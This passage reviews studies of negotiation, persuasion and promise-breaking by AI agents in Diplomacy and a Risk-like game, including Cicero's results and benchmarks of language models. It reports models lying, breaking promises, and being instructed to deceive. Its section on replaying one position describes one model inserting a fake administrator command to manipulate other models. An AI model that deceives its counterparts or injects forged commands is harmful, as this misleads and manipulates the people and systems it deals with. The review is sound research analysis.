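- Player $i$ persuades player $j$ if $i$ suggests $a$ to $j$, and $a \notin I_j$ but $a \in F_j$.

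For example, France may plan to move its army from Gascony to Spain. If England suggests using that army to support the attack on Burgundy instead, and France does so, England has persuaded France.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments per 100 messages | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76 | 10.9% |
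| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57 | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often with other people. People also broke more commitments than Cicero did.

The second finding is less certain than it looks because the automatic method for detecting broken commitments makes errors. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The method caught 20 of them but also wrongly flagged 19 other messages. In one, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if its unit was dislodged, and the parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia. False alarms therefore occurred in about 0.4 percent of messages, which is nearly as large as the gap between the rates at which Cicero and people broke commitments to each other. People and Cicero write differently, so the method may wrongly flag one more often than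 the other and distort that gap.

The method also misses lies about relationships. A human playing Italy welcomed an alliance with Turkey and later deceived Turkey, but had not promised any specific move that the parser could check.

### Lies that people admitted to

Human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected were lies. They marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that lies to Cicero made up 3.7 percent of all human messages and lies to people 0.6 percent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3 percent for Cicero and 2.0 percent for people. People still lied more often to Cicero, but by a factor of less than three rather than six.

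Human players also trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They suspected 14.4 percent of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people, although Cicero apparently broke fewer commitments. Their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lies. Among the messages that people sent each other, recipients correctly identified only five lies.

Some players broke promises they had marked as truthful. For example, Germany asked France, played by a human, to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked the answer as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. Either the player changed plans later, as Cicero does, or the label was wrong.

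### Why Cicero's wins did not show negotiating skill

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. But Cicero was less persuasive than the people it beat, which suggests that it won mainly through better tactics. A planner derived from expert no-press agents could win many games with only passable conversation.

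Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested this without people, in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Those three wrote normally in a third of the games, sent only messages about game actions in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Messages about game actions produced the best results, adding 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

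So Cicero's messages gave it little or no advantage over nonsense, at least among copies of itself. These copies already share habits and can predict each other well, so they have less to settle through messages. But DeepMind's negotiators also played against copies with identical tactics, and contracts gave them a large advantage. One likely reason for the difference is that they searched for joint plans and could rely on their partners to carry them out, whereas Cicero's messages were not binding.

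Talk may matter more against people. Human players would probably see someone who sent nonsense as an easy target, so Cicero could need decent conversation to win even if something else makes it better than its rivals. One could measure the value of conversation by having the same planner play people with its messages restricted. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten such games, but so few would reveal only a very large drop in performance.

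The persuasion figures also need some caution, because they show that a player changed plans after a suggestion but not that the suggestion caused the change. France might have seen for itself that the attack on Burgundy needed support. A suggestion also counts as a failure if the other player was already planning to follow it. A program that predicts people well and proposes what they are about to do anyway would therefore look unpersuasive.

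Prejudice may also have played a part, since players might reject advice from Cicero that they would take from a person. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that some opponents were computers, and by the end of a game the players were good at telling which (an F-score of 0.81, where 1 would mean identifying every Cicero and mistaking no person for one). Researchers could test for this prejudice by hiding who wrote each message, or by having people pass on Cicero's suggestions in their own words.

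### Switching the messages off

Language models make it cheaper to play the same game with and without talk. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, did this with two to five agents sharing the seven powers. They gave the model under test the same powers each time and kept its opponents the same. The table shows how many supply centers three of the models held at the end, first without messages and then with them:

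| Agents | Powers of the tested model | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27, then 15 | 22, then 18 | 16, then 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20, then 10 | 15, then 18 | 6, then 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17, then 10 | 15, then 17 | 7, then 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15, then 4 | 1, then 6 | 0, then 1 |

OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the three without messages, did much worse with them in every setting. The other two usually did slightly better.

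Each number appears to come from a single game, so most of these differences mean little. The pattern for o1 is harder to dismiss, but if messages made no difference and each result was equally likely to rise or fall, four falls in a row would still happen one time in 16.

Yao and colleagues suggest that negotiating disrupts o1's reasoning, but its orders in the four-agent games look more like those of an agent that had agreed to leave its neighbors alone. With messages, the success rate of its moves rose from 70 to 85 percent, and that of its attacks rose from 44 to 83 percent. However, it attempted only 12 attacks with messages, compared with 64 without. This is partly because it had fewer units, but attacks also fell from 40 to 16 percent of its moves.

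The messages fit this explanation. In another game, with six models, Yao and colleagues had a language model label 1,864 messages. They found that o1 sent about nine messages promoting peace for every one promoting conflict, by far the highest ratio. The other players also accepted 67 percent of o1's proposals, a higher share than for any other model. As in the Diplomacy league, getting other players to agree did not guarantee success in the game.

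Messages let every player talk, so o1 may also have lost ground because its opponents cooperated against it. That can't explain the two-agent game, in which GPT-4o ran all the other powers and there was no third party. With only two players and a fixed number of centers, o1 could have ignored the messages. It finished with 12 fewer centers, so either GPT-4o persuaded it not to attack or o1 did badly by chance. Playing each setting 50 times would show which explanation is right.

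*Democratizing Diplomacy* reports a similar comparison between o3, a later OpenAI model, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a gap that luck alone would produce about 2 percent of the time. With messages, the gap was 0.65 points, which luck alone could easily produce.

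The researchers had noticed that other powers stayed friendly toward o3 even when it had a large army. They suspected that these good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. The results are consistent with this, but they don't establish that messages changed the gap, because the difference between 3.1 and 0.65 is less than one standard error, judging from the reported p-values.

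### Replaying one position

Most of the noise in a full game comes from what happens before and after the negotiation being studied. *Democratizing Diplomacy* therefore introduces Critical State Analysis, a method in which researchers save a position, change one thing, and replay a single phase 30 to 120 times. This uses about one eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games, and an experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10.

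They used it to test persuasion from a position in the spring of 1920, in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relations by one method, such as reasoning, a sincere apology or a lie. Three models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials of each method, and Mistral-Small played the other powers. The researchers counted a success whenever a power stopped calling Turkey an enemy.

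Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which achieved almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, and GPT-4.1-mini had little success with any argument, honest or dishonest.

But GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with the sixth method, a fake command. Turkey inserted a line that claimed to come from an administrator and told the recipient to obey. This worked 31 percent of the time across the experiment, compared with 11 percent for lies, and moved relations more than twice as far as the other methods. The fake command exploits how language models follow instructions, and a human player would probably just find it odd.

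Because the board is the same in every trial, tactical skill can't explain the differences between methods, so the replays are much better evidence of cause than a comparison of whole games. However, they cover only one position and one model as the target, and they measure only how a power labels Turkey. A power could upgrade Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and still attack it that same turn. Comparing the powers' orders with and without the apology would be a better test, and the saved position makes that easy.

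### Promises judged by language models

Broken promises are harder to count in ordinary language than in formal contracts, because someone first has to decide which statements are promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* used one copy of GPT-4o to pick out promises by the model playing France, and another to judge whether its next orders kept them. It tested four models this way, with eight games each.

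Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent. All four models broke promises to support another unit or join an attack more often than promises to stay neutral or not to attack:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
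| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

These rates are much higher than the 1 or 2 percent in the games with Cicero, but the Cicero figures were percentages of all messages, most of which contained no promises.

The researchers think the models keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a support order must match another player's move exactly. In the main benchmark, the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so they could have mistaken a botched support order for a deliberate betrayal. One could distinguish errors from betrayals by asking a model, before it gives its orders, whether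 it still intends to keep the promise.

The judges are also less reliable than their agreement suggests. On a sample of 50 messages, they agreed 84 percent of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All the judges in this check were copies of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so they may share the same mistakes. A comparison with human judges would have been more informative.

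### Tactics in 4,000 human games

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares players' tactics with their success in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, checked every message for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring, and expressing personal thoughts.

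To test the labels, three of the researchers marked 128 messages by hand. They agreed with each other fairly well, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with them moderately on average, and more closely than crowd workers had. It was good at spotting apologies and compliments but less reliable on personal thoughts.

All eight tactics were positively but weakly correlated with gaining supply centers that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. Even discussing moves accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in players' gains. A statistical model using all the tactics and message length correctly predicted whether a player would succeed about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

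Players who write more also use more of every tactic. After the researchers controlled for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but reassurance and sharing information were now associated with smaller ones. The result for reassurance may arise because players reassure others more often when they have given them cause to worry.

Even the remaining correlations don't show that rapport helps players win centers. A player who is doing well has more units to discuss and more neighbors who want to be friends, while one about to be eliminated may stop writing. Experienced players may also be more talkative and better at tactics. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners and losers who held the same number of centers. Winners still used more negotiation tactics, most clearly when both had five or six centers, but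 two players with five centers can be in very different positions.

Three fairly small language models in this study each wrote replies to messages from 1,000 human negotiations, but they didn't play Diplomacy themselves. Their mix of tactics differed from people's, and in particular they offered fewer personal thoughts and reassurances than people did. Training on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain centers brought the models' style closer to the human one, but nobody tested whether it also helped them gain centers. If rapport is a result of success rather than a cause, a model could learn to write like a successful player without playing any better.

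### Cooperate to Compete

A researcher can test whether a tactic causes success by telling some agents to use it and comparing them with others that weren't told. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), using a simpler conquest game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to reach their goal wins. Players can see only their own territories and the neighboring ones. On each turn, a player may place troops on another player's territory to help that player, and may open one private conversation. Any agreements players make are not binding.

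The researchers chose this game partly because they think Diplomacy rewards raw planning more than coordination, and they cite Wongkamjan and colleagues' findings on Cicero as evidence. They used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and changed one agent at a time over 162 starting positions:

| Change to one agent | Win rate | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
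| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to deal with one partner only | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

An agent that couldn't negotiate won little more than half as often as one that could. This comparison removes negotiation for only one player, unlike those in *SPIN-Bench*, so it measures how much that player loses by being left out. As with DeepMind's contracts, it can't show whether negotiation benefits the whole group.

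No single result is overwhelming, since a p-value of about 0.02 will turn up fairly often by luck in five comparisons. But all five changes had the effect the researchers expected, which makes the overall pattern more convincing.

The instruction to deceive changed what the agents said much more than what they did. The share of negotiations with a deceptive message, as judged from the agents' private reasoning, rose from 21 to 83 percent, while the share of agreements they kept fell only from 71 to 62 percent. Most of the added deception must therefore have been something other than breaking agreements, such as hiding a goal, and a count of kept agreements would have missed it.

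The ideas for harder bargaining and seeking support came from watching people play. In 82 games, each with one person and three language models, the people won 41.5 percent of the time. In the same positions, a typical model won 22.0 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent. People promised support 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the typical model, and seemed more inclined to make counteroffers.

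O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable partners than the models, but this holds only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements, compared with 77.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.2 percent for the typical model. The difference between people and the typical model could easily be due to chance.

### The price of real conversation

All these methods let players do things that contracts and formal languages rule out, such as inventing an offer from Italy, apologizing for last year's attack, or staying vague about which fleet will help in the south. People can take part without learning a special protocol, and a program must cope with their grudges and suspicions to do well.

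However, measuring what negotiation contributed takes far more games. If better messages raised one seat's win rate from 14.3 to 19.3 percent, an experiment would need about 870 games with those messages and 870 without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. DeepMind could run 10,000 games per setting because its experiments needed no human players and its agents wrote no prose.

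Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each person at least $70 per game. Their 24 games had 69 human seats, so this comes to about $200 per game, and 1,740 games would cost about $350,000. Using language models as opponents is much cheaper. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, testing one model over 20 games cost between $15 and $250. But a negotiator that learns what works on Mistral-Small may learn to send fake administrator commands, so tests against models still need some games with people to check whether the skill carries over.
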